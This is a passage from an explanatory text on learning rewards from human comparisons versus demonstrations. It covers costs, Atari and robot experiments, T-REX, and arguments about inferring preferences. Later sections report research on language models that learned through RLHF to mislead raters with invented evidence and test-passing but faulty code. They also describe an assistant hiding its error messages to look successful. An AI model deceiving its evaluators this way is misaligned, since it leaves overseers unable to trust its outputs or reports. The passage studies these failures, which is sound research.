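In the 2017 experiments, contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons, about five hours' work, would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, while renting a computer for one Atari run cost about $25. They saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of comparisons further, since human feedback already cost about as much as computing. Their estimate leaves out recruiting and instructing the contractors and checking their work, so the true cost was probably higher.

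Comparisons also required little skill. The contractors read one or two sentences about each task before they started judging, whereas a demonstrator has to be good at the task. Lambert makes the same point about language models in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, where he says it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The gap narrows in specialised subjects, since someone who can't follow a proof can't tell which of two proofs is correct. According to Lambert, buyers have to book data work in mathematical reasoning and coding weeks ahead.

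### Information per hour

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A contractor who answers every five seconds therefore gives at most 720 bits an hour. (Allowing ties raises the limit to about 1.6 bits per answer.) In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) observed that their raters made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of answers, which lowers the information in each choice to 0.5 to 0.7 bits and the total to roughly 400 to 500 bits an hour. They estimated a few hundred bits an hour.

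Someone playing the game produces far more. An Atari player makes about 15 choices a second among 18 possible actions, and each choice carries at most log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits. An hour of play therefore contains at most

15 × 3,600 × 4.17 ≈ 225,000 bits,

about 300 times as many as an hour of comparisons.

Most of those bits reveal little about the goal. A player who holds the joystick to the left for a second makes 15 identical choices, and all but the first are easy to predict. In Pong, most of the 18 combinations of stick and button have the same effect as another combination. Many moves also make sense under almost any goal. A player jumps over a skull whether she wants treasure, a high score or just to stay alive.

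The courier's trips show how small the figure can be. Each trip contains hundreds of small steering corrections, but only the choice among three routes reveals anything about the courier's priorities, and that choice carries at most 1.6 bits. The 100 trips averaged 10.6 minutes, so the courier supplied at most about nine bits an hour about the goal. A dispatcher who compared two routes on a map every five seconds could supply up to 720 bits an hour.

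The other bits are still useful because they show the machine how to do the task. A learner that explores at random may never reach the parts of a game where the goal matters, but a recording shows it how to get there.

### Nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues tested how much each source adds to the other. They used six games from the 2017 experiments and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which agents do very badly without demonstrations because random exploration so rarely finds a reward. An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. The researchers trained agents in four ways:

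- *Imitation only.* The agent copies the tester's play and has no reward model.
- *Comparisons only.* This is the 2017 method with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.
- *Both.* The agent first copies the tester, then trains against a reward model fitted to comparisons of its own clips.
- *Both, with automatic labels.* The system also pairs clips from the agent's first attempts with clips of the tester and records the tester's clip as the better one. With the largest budget, this produced 1,000 extra comparisons at no cost in human time.

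Every set-up except imitation ran with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 comparisons. In most runs a program answered according to the true game score, and contractors answered in some runs of the third set-up. At the paper's rate of 750 answers an hour, 6,800 comparisons would take about nine hours to judge. The demonstrations took far less time, 12 to 84 minutes per game at 15 actions a second.

| Game | Demonstrations (minutes) | Tester's average score | Agent, comparisons only | Agent, both with automatic labels |
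|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 43 | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 12 | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 47 | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | 20 | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 84 | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 64 | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Hero | 37 | 71,023 | No gain from more answers | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 12 | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |

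The agents' scores come from runs with 6,800 synthetic answers. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress when trained on comparisons alone. A rater can only choose between things the agent has done, and when the agent scores no points in either clip, the comparison gives the reward model very little information.

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. On Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the smallest number of comparisons beat an agent with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. The first required about three hours of human time and the second about nine. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half worked about as well as all of them.

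Demonstrations made no significant difference on several of the other games and hurt performance on Enduro, where the tester had played poorly. The evidence for the time saving also comes mainly from experiments in which a program generated the answers. When contractors replaced the program, results were similar on most games but clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Each condition with human answers had only one run.

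Ibarz and colleagues give inconsistent counts of the games in which comparisons improved on imitation. The abstract lists seven of nine, but the results section lists every game except Private Eye, which makes eight. They plotted the imitation scores in a bar chart but did not tabulate them, so the count cannot be checked against exact figures. The two counts may refer to different amounts of feedback, since in the discussion they report the seven wins for about 1,000 comparisons. In six games the combined method beat imitation at every budget. On Private Eye, adding comparisons seriously hurt performance unless the agent also had the automatic labels.

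The best agents still scored far below the tester on six games. One reason is that a comparison records which option is better but not by how much, so a rater who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 to 10. In Seaquest, the agent never learned to surface to deliver rescued divers. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to comparisons failing to convey how much more delivering divers was worth than shooting enemies.

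### Comparisons have to continue

Leike's group cited the experiment with frozen reward models as a warning about agents gaming the reward model, but it is also relevant to cost. A finished reward model should have made learning easier, but a new agent trained on one did not do significantly better on any game than an agent that had received fresh feedback throughout, and it did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

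The agent kept exploiting loopholes only when the feedback stopped. Until then, raters could mark down a loophole as soon as the agent started to use it. The developer pays for a demonstration once, but has to keep buying comparisons for as long as the agent's behaviour changes.

Language-model developers have a similar recurring cost. Lambert advises them to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are training, or a close relative, because models differ in how they answer. Developers can reuse written demonstrations with the next model.

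### One budget for both

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, asked how a developer with a fixed amount of data should divide it between written answers and comparisons. They did over 1,000 training runs on language models of up to eight billion parameters, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to fit the comparisons without training a separate reward model, so their results concern the value of the data, not RLHF as a whole.

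Below 1,000 examples, written answers alone worked best. With larger budgets, giving more of the budget to comparisons worked best. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter written answers did as well as 20,000 examples with three quarters written answers.

Comparisons alone did poorly, particularly in mathematics. The untrained model often replied with a single word or phrase, and direct preference optimisation penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, so the model did not properly learn to work step by step. Spending a tenth of the budget on written answers fixed this. This resembles the Atari results, where a few demonstrations brought the agent close enough to the right behaviour for comparisons to improve it.

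*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) compares learning a reward function from demonstrations, from comparisons and from both in simulated control tasks. Its method treats a demonstration as better than anything the agent has done, much as the automatic labels do. Averaged over 16 runs per condition, demonstrations alone scored 3,000 on Ant and comparisons alone scored 1,510, while the two were nearly equal on Half-Cheetah. An even mixture did better than either source alone on Half-Cheetah and a small grid world, but demonstrations alone did best on Ant and a moon-landing task.

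The researchers set these budgets by finding how much of each source their method needed to do moderately well, then using half of each amount for the mixture. The budgets were not equal in hours or dollars, and programs supplied all the feedback. The experiment shows that the sources can complement each other, but it cannot show which takes people less time or money to provide.

How a learner combines demonstrations and comparisons also matters. The usual approach, learning a reward by IRL and then refining it with comparisons, reached at most 1,540 on Half-Cheetah with the mixed data, compared with 5,650 for the new method.

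*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses demonstrations to choose which comparisons to ask for. People teaching a robot to carry a knife through a kitchen may steer clear of the stove but forget to keep the blade away from bystanders. The robot detects which aspects of the task the demonstrations covered poorly, asks for comparisons that differ in those aspects, and tells the person what to look at. In simulation, this beat a standard method for choosing questions by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few.

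### Current prices

Public figures on price are scarce. Bhatia (2026), in *Post-training an LLM with human data*, a guide from the data-collection company Prolific, remarks on how little the public literature reports about what either kind of data costs or how long it takes to collect. Raghavendra and colleagues give these prices per example, taking the human ones from earlier projects:

| Who produces it | Written answer | Comparison |
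|---|---|---|
| A person | $0.50–1.00 | $0.67 |
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, at February 2025 prices | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |

They summarise the human prices as a written answer costing one to two times as much as a comparison. Their own figures range from 0.75 to 1.5 times, so a comparison may cost more than a written answer. The prices come from different projects with different tasks, and they are too low to pay for an expert's time. Still, for ordinary text, comparisons do not seem to have the large price advantage that people often assume.

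Human comparisons are now a substantial expense at the scale of a commercial model. Lambert puts the cost of collecting them well at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and treats a six-week contract for about $500,000 as a small one. Teams often discard much of the early data. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, a blog post, estimates that human data for the later stages of training costs more than the computing. That estimate covers all kinds of human data, including expert answers, rather than comparisons alone, but it does show that the $36 figure from 2017 is a poor guide to later budgets.

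At the prices above, a comparison by GPT-4o costs about a six-hundredth as much as a human one. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* that machine labels did not work well in this stage of training until models as capable as GPT-4 arrived. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning gives the rule of thumb that human comparisons are noisy but not very biased, and machine comparisons are the reverse. A developer can average out noise by buying more labels, but more labels from the same model repeat its bias. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a compromise that sends some comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

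Machine-written answers also became cheap. GPT-4o's comparisons cost half as much as its written answers, but both cost a fraction of a cent each, so the difference rarely determines the choice between them.

Researchers have also found ways to get more from each human judgement. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators judged the same pair of robot videos on several qualities at once, which made each label about 1.85 times faster to collect. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends having people pick the best of a larger set when human labels are the bottleneck. Picking the best of four answers gives up to two bits of information, compared with one for a pair, but the rater has four answers to read. When a model does the judging, the paper recommends using more sets of a smaller size.

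### Where the cost explanation holds

The ease of giving comparisons best explains why researchers chose them for behaviour that nobody can demonstrate, such as Hopper's backflip, and for tasks where untrained people can judge a short clip in seconds. It explains much less about Atari, where 20 minutes of recorded play could achieve results that nine hours of comparisons could not.

The price of demonstrations also cannot explain why language model developers learned rewards from comparisons, because they kept buying demonstrations. Lambert describes the early training of these models as starting from carefully written human answers, with comparisons added afterwards. Developers could have tried to infer a reward from the answers they already owned, without paying for more human work. Instead, they cloned those answers and bought comparisons to learn the reward. The results of Raghavendra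 and colleagues suggest a better reason for buying comparisons. Once a model had learned from some written answers, adding comparisons improved it more than adding the same number of answers.

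## What goes wrong when the demonstrator makes mistakes?

A learner that copies a person's behaviour, or infers a goal from it, also learns her mistakes unless it can tell them apart from her intentions. This problem is more fundamental than the cost of demonstrations, because more recordings of someone who keeps making the same mistake do not help. Critics of IRL argue that the learner rarely becomes much better than its teacher. Some also argue that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from their mistakes in pursuing it.

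### Why the learner stays at the demonstrator's level

Ng and Russell looked for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. Suppose the courier stops at a bakery for ten minutes on every trip. Any reward that makes his trips optimal has to make the stop worthwhile, and a robot trained on that reward will stop at the bakery too. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) called this a critical flaw in existing methods, which tied the learner's performance to the demonstrator's by looking for a reward that justified the demonstrations.

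Maximum-entropy IRL allows for mistakes by assuming *noisy rationality*, meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Under this assumption, a courier who takes the canal path on 50 trips out of 100 likes it best and strays from it at random. A robot trained on the inferred reward takes the canal path every time, so it does better than the courier by his own standard.

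A noisy-rational model can handle a demonstrator's mistakes as long as they are random. Rohin Shah, who studied the problem as a graduate student at Berkeley, explained in a podcast interview with Filan that repeated mistakes mislead it. The model treats each departure from the best action as an independent chance error. If a person makes the same mistake every time she is in the same situation, it is unlikely that chance caused all of them, so the model assigns a higher probability to her having wanted what she did.

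### A false belief that looks like a goal

Fitting the courier's 100 trips gave a penalty for a crossing about 0.23 points larger than the penalty for a minute. Suppose he cares only about time, at 0.23 points a minute, and doesn't mind crossing roads, but believes that every crossing means a two-minute wait at the lights. He has never timed his trips, so he doesn't know that the wait disappeared when the council retimed the lights last year.

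| Route | Actual minutes | Minutes he expects | Reward he expects | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 12 | 12 | −2.76 | 49% |
| High street | 10 | 14 | −3.22 | 31% |
| Back lane | 8 | 16 | −3.68 | 20% |

These shares match his recorded trips to within about one percentage point. A learner that is given the real times and assumes noisy rationality can fit the trips only by inferring that he dislikes crossings. It therefore trains a robot that always takes the canal path, which is the worst of the three routes for a courier who cares only about time.

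Recording more trips would only make the learner more confident in the wrong reward. Recording the demonstrator in other towns would let the learner distinguish between rewards that fit his trips in one town equally well, but he would take his mistaken belief about traffic lights with him. The learner would therefore settle on 0.23 points per minute and 0.46 per crossing, which is wrong even though it predicts his behaviour very well everywhere.

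Steinhardt and Evans collected cases like this in a post about IRL with a *misspecified* model, one that does not include the true explanation of the behaviour. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew this will infer that she wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting her passwords, a learner that does not account for forgetting will infer that she enjoys resetting them.

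In a small simulation, Alice has nine days to write a paper. She cares about finishing it but puts it off until the last day. The learner is given how unpleasant the work is and has to infer how much she values the result. One version of the learner assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After she had relaxed for six days, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished it on the last day, this version attributed all her behavior to noise and returned roughly to its starting estimate. The other version allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate costs, as people often do, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

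The choice of error model therefore determined which reward the learner inferred, and a learner cannot always find the right error model by checking each one's predictions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A theory that includes the goal could be right every time, but small errors in how it describes her plan might pull its accuracy below 99 per cent. A learner judged on accuracy would then choose the wrong theory.

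### Ranking bad demonstrations

Brown's group tried to get past the demonstrator's level by adding one piece of information, an ordering of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, *Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation* (T-REX), looks for a reward function that explains the ranking. If the slowest run ranks lowest and the fastest ranks highest, speed probably accounts for the order, and a reward for speed keeps rising beyond the fastest run in the set. Training reduces

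loss = −Σ log [exp(R(better)) / (exp(R(worse)) + exp(R(better)))]

where the sum covers pairs of clips and R is a clip's total reward. This is the Bradley–Terry loss from the 2017 experiments without the allowances for ties and random answers. It also disposes of the reward that is zero everywhere, which cannot explain why one run ranks above another.

In their main tests, Brown and colleagues used programs as demonstrators. They trained an agent on the true reward and saved its policy at intervals, so that early versions performed badly and later ones better. They then ranked the saved versions' runs by true score. For each Atari game, they recorded 12 full episodes and cut them into 6,000 pairs of clips, each clip 50 to 100 observations long, and labelled each pair by the ranks of the episodes. The clip from the better episode never started earlier in the game than the other clip, which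 pushed the reward model towards giving higher rewards for progress. In Enduro, agents trained using short clips scored zero, so the researchers used 2,000 pairs of full episodes with some observations removed. For the simulated robots, they used 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips. A new agent then trained on the reward model without further feedback.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* compares T-REX with two methods that imitate the demonstrator. *Behavioural cloning from observation* (BCO) infers the demonstrator's actions from the recordings and then clones them. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) rewards a policy for behaviour that a classifier can't tell from the demonstrations. On the robots, the score is the distance travelled.

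| Robot and number of demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | Agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| Half-Cheetah, 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 23.6 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| Half-Cheetah, 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
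| Hopper, 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant, 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant, 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

T-REX agents traveled farther than the best demonstration in seven of the eight sets of demonstrations, and on Hopper they twice came close to matching an agent trained on the true reward. With 40 demonstrations on Ant, T-REX did far worse than the best demonstration because its learned reward tracked the true reward less closely.

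The Atari results include a second test in which people supplied the rankings.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true score | BCO | GAIL | T-REX, ranked by people | Accuracy of people's rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
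| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 | 1,005 | 85% |

When demonstrations were ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best one on seven of eight games and more than doubled its score on four. Each figure is the best of three training runs, which somewhat overstates the method's performance. The Q*bert result also depended heavily on luck. The learned reward predicted true scores poorly there, but the agent found a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, for luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the reward model gave higher rewards to long games with no clear winner, much like the endless rallies in the 2017 experiments.

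On Hopper, T-REX held up well when neighbouring runs in the ranking were swapped, until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. In the human test on Atari, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched pairs of episodes and picked the better one. Six people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. These labels agreed with the true scores only 59 to 88 per cent of the time. T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five games, but it scored zero on Enduro, where the labels were barely better than guesses.

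They also ranked the robots' runs by date instead of using a judge, assuming that the learner had improved with practice. This version beat the best demonstration in the same seven sets. Results were more mixed with recordings of human novices, ranked by true score. T-REX far outscored the best novice at Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but it failed at Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pac-Man, which involve navigating a maze and balancing several aims.

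T-REX weakens the practical objection to IRL. It shows that a learner can outperform even the best of a set of poor demonstrations if they are ranked. Twelve episodes form only 66 pairs, so judging them takes little time compared with the thousands of comparisons in the Atari work of Ibarz and colleagues. T-REX scored higher on three of the seven games the two projects had in common, although its demonstrations were far worse. But the ranking consists of comparisons, so the result also supports the researchers who thought that judgements of behaviour were better evidence than demonstrations.

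### Can behaviour alone reveal what people want?

In a post on what he called the easy goal inference problem, Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, argued more generally against relying on observed behaviour. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He thought the problem was far from solved even with these advantages.

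Christiano argued that a machine needs to infer an expert's goals only if it is meant to do better than her, since it can match her by copying. To do better, it must know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard, and that requires a model of her mistakes. In his words, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Models are usually improved by making their predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces her mistakes too. Christiano doubted that writing down how people fall short of their goals would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

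He thought a simple error model was good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, which people do fairly rationally, but he did not expect it to work for designing a city or running a company. IRL's best-known successes, such as predicting the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, came on narrow tasks of this kind. The 2017 paper gave a different reason for setting IRL aside, so it is hard to know how much his argument influenced the shift to preference comparisons.

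Mindermann and Armstrong prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that favouring the simplest explanation of an irrational person's behaviour isn't enough to infer their preferences. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The learner sees the behaviour perfectly and must infer both the reward function and the planner.

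Observed behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for every reward function some planner would produce that behaviour. One such planner ignores its reward and always does the same thing. An earlier theorem then implies that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some candidate reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually escape this kind of result by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that simplicity doesn't work here, because some absurd explanations are very simple. Applied to the courier, three of them are:

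- He wants nothing and follows fixed habits.
- At each junction he wants exactly the turn he makes, and he always does what he wants most at that moment.
- He hates every turn he makes, and he always does what he hates most.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, which any explanation must contain in some form. The sensible explanation is that the courier wants to save time and misjudges the lights. Reversing both his goal and his planning gives another explanation, in which he wants to waste time but, with the same misjudgement, plans to get the opposite of what he wants. This reversal adds only a few symbols, so a preference for simple explanations is not enough to choose between the two.

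The last step, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. One is that a full account of someone's biases contains information that her behaviour does not, but this doesn't establish the conclusion. The laws of physics also contain more than a list of observed events, since they cover what would have happened otherwise, and they may still be the shortest way to generate the list. A critic can reasonably hope that the true account of a human mind would also be the simplest, but this hope is weaker for minds than for physics, because people may not contain anything that divides neatly into a goal and a method of pursuing it. The mirror-image problem remains even if the conjecture fails.

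Mindermann and Armstrong left open the possibility of inferring preferences. People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation. A learner would need some of these assumptions, which Mindermann and Armstrong call normative.

In 2019, as Shah explained to Filan, he and three colleagues trained a neural network to learn a simulated person's planner and reward together. When they trained it only to match the person's behaviour, an agent that pursued the learned rewards earned about zero on average. They then tried two added assumptions. The first was that the person plans almost optimally, so they trained the planner network to plan well before letting it adjust to her behaviour. The second was that the learner already knows her goals in some tasks, so it can learn her biases there and apply them elsewhere. Both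 versions also assumed that she plans in the same way in similar situations. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), Shah and his colleagues concluded that learning general biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

Hong's group asked how accurate the model of the person has to be. They proved that for any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model and yet leads the learner to a badly wrong reward. But such a demonstrator has to deviate from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely. The expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model under an additional condition, which is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. Some simple navigation problems violate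 this condition.

The courier meets it. Suppose the learner has seen him in enough towns to determine his reward, and the courier overestimates every wait by the same amount. The learner then mistakenly adds 0.23 to the penalty per crossing for each minute of overestimate. If the overestimate is less than a minute, the robot still takes the back lane, which is the right route for him.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. They recorded ten people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position. Its estimate steadily improved as its model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards what they actually did. The test involved a single unknown number and assumed that the data could identify it, so it is weak evidence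 about inferring a person's values. But it shows that the impossibility result need not matter much in small tasks, where researchers can measure how people err.

### Is judging easier than doing?

These theoretical objections also apply to comparisons. Choosing a clip is an action too, and any set of choices fits both a rater who picks what she likes and one with the opposite tastes who picks what she dislikes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) treats learning from comparisons and from demonstrations as two cases of one framework, in which the learner infers a reward from human actions and has to assume how people choose them. The practical case for comparisons is that this assumption may be more accurate for a choice between two clips than for a hundred trips across town.

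The agenda of Leike and colleagues depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging is easier than doing, meaning that it takes less labour or effort, or fewer insights. They acknowledged that yes-or-no questions are an exception, about as hard to mark as to answer because the marker has to know the answer. But they expected the assumption to hold again if the user also wanted an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than writing one.

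The Mechanical Turk rankings are a modest test of this. Workers ranked two Breakout episodes correctly 88 per cent of the time, but on Enduro they did little better than chance. The 2017 contractors, who had played each game first and compared much shorter clips, judged Enduro well enough to train a successful agent. The way researchers ask for a judgement may therefore matter as much as the task.

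Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a case very close to the one Leike and colleagues expected to be safe. A language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was correct, and earned more when they were right. In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and could run their own tests. The researchers compared the models' answers before and after RLHF on 250 questions for each task.

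The reading models were trained against two different reward models. One had learned from general comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers. The other had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments on similar reading questions. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This stood in for human judgement, since the students mostly wrote simple tests themselves.

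| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general comparisons | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved of them more. The readers in the second row ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance when there are two possible answers. After RLHF, the reading models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the students' tests but failed on harder inputs.

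Time pressure explains part of this. The passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so nobody could finish it in three minutes. People can judge these questions well when they have time, and the benchmark's correct answers come from groups of three to five readers with no time limit. But the task-specific reward model had also learned from people who worked without a time limit, and the model trained against it misled readers just as badly. The models had only seven billion parameters and the experiments are from 2024, so the figures do not describe current systems. The experiments still show that an explanation does not always make an answer easy to judge, because a policy trained for approval can learn to write persuasive explanations.

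A demonstrator's mistakes stay the same while the machine learns from her, but a policy can learn to produce answers that a rater wrongly approves, because those answers earn a reward.

### When the rater can't see everything

Raters can also go wrong without making any error of reasoning, if they see only part of what happened. The robot hand of 2017 that only seemed to grasp its object was an early case. Lang and colleagues, who include Russell and Dragan, two of the four authors of CIRL, worked out what RLHF learns in general when this happens. They assume that the rater sees some observations of each trajectory, forms a belief about what probably took place, and compares the rewards she expects:

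P(A preferred to B) = exp(E(A)) / (exp(E(A)) + exp(E(B)))

When an evaluator sees only part of a trajectory A, her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with E(A) in place of the true reward R(A). E(A) is the average reward of all the trajectories that could have produced what she saw, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Standard RLHF treats E(A) as if it were R(A), so it trains the policy to produce behaviour that looks good to her.

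Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points to the user, leaving the computer alone is worth 0, and a botched installation is worth −4. If the user sees an empty log, she thinks there is a three in four chance that the assistant did nothing and a one in four chance that it hid a failure, so she values the log at −1. She would then prefer a hidden failure to a visible one about 95 per cent of the time, although they are equally bad.

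The learned reward also makes the assistant try too often. Under the true reward, an attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 40 per cent of the time. But the learned reward gives −1 both for doing nothing and for failing secretly, so any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

Lang and colleagues use *deceptive inflation* for a policy that appears to earn more reward than it does. They use *overjustification* for a policy that gives up real reward to make a better impression, for instance by filling the log with needless detail to prove that it is working. They prove that when each state of the world always produces the same observation, a policy that is optimal under standard RLHF either is truly optimal or shows at least one of these faults.

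The researchers then asked what the learner could recover if it knew the rater's beliefs. In some cases the rater's answers still determine every trajectory's reward up to a constant, as they would if she saw everything, but in others they leave enough ambiguity to allow arbitrarily bad policies. Small experiments showed that modelling the rater's beliefs can improve performance, but someone has to specify those beliefs. If the dispatcher compares routes on a map that shows no times, and shares the courier's mistake about the traffic lights, her answers will favour the canal path for the same reason his trips did. To correct for this, the learner would need a model of her mistaken beliefs, and Christiano doubted that anyone could write that kind of model for demonstrators.

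## Did adversarial inverse methods fail to scale?

IRL would face a practical obstacle even with perfect demonstrators. Maximum-entropy IRL has to divide by the sum of exp(R) over every possible trajectory, which nobody can compute for a robot arm or an Atari game. In 2016 and 2017, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford found ways around this. The most developed, adversarial IRL, trains a reward and a policy against each other, which is often unstable. IRL may have lost out because it did not yet work on large problems. It failed on Atari in 2018, but by 2021 it worked on simulated robots, and one group reported expert-level play on Atari too.

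### Why the sum is out of reach

An Atari player who makes 15 choices a second among 18 actions can produce about 10¹⁸⁸ different sequences in ten seconds. A robot arm can produce infinitely many, because the force on each joint varies continuously. Ziebart's backward calculation needs a complete map, so it can't help a robot that handles unfamiliar objects.

The learner also needs the sum again after each adjustment to the reward, because the adjustment changes exp(R) for every trajectory. As Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) explain in *Guided Cost Learning*, most early methods solved a whole reinforcement learning problem after each adjustment to find out what an agent with the new reward would do. That is impractical when the problem is hard to solve even once.

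### Estimating the sum from samples

Finn and colleagues estimated the sum from trajectories that the robot had tried. Written with rewards instead of their costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, the estimate is

Z ≈ average of exp(R) / q

where q is the probability with which the robot's policy produced each trajectory. Dividing by q corrects for the policy's habits, so a route that the robot seldom takes counts for more when it appears.

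The estimate can still be badly wrong. Under the delivery company's reward, the true sum over the three routes is 0.00373. If the robot takes the back lane on 90 per cent of trips and each of the other routes on 5 per cent, there is a 35 per cent chance that its first ten trips all use the back lane. The estimate is then 0.00037, a tenth of the true value. If one of the ten trips follows the canal instead, the estimate is 0.0053, which is too high.

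The estimate is exact when the policy takes each route in proportion to exp(R), but only a policy already trained on the right reward would do that. Finn and colleagues therefore improved the policy and the reward together. The robot tries a few trajectories, the learner updates the reward using everything tried so far, and the robot improves its policy slightly before trying again. Reward fitting thus takes place inside the reinforcement learning loop, the reverse of earlier methods.

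The method worked on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People guided the robot's arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks. It then placed a plate in a rack on every attempt and poured almonds into a cup on 85 per cent of attempts. With an earlier sampling method, it succeeded on 0 and 10 per cent of attempts, respectively. With a hand-written reward for the plate task, the robot moved so roughly that it cracked a plate.

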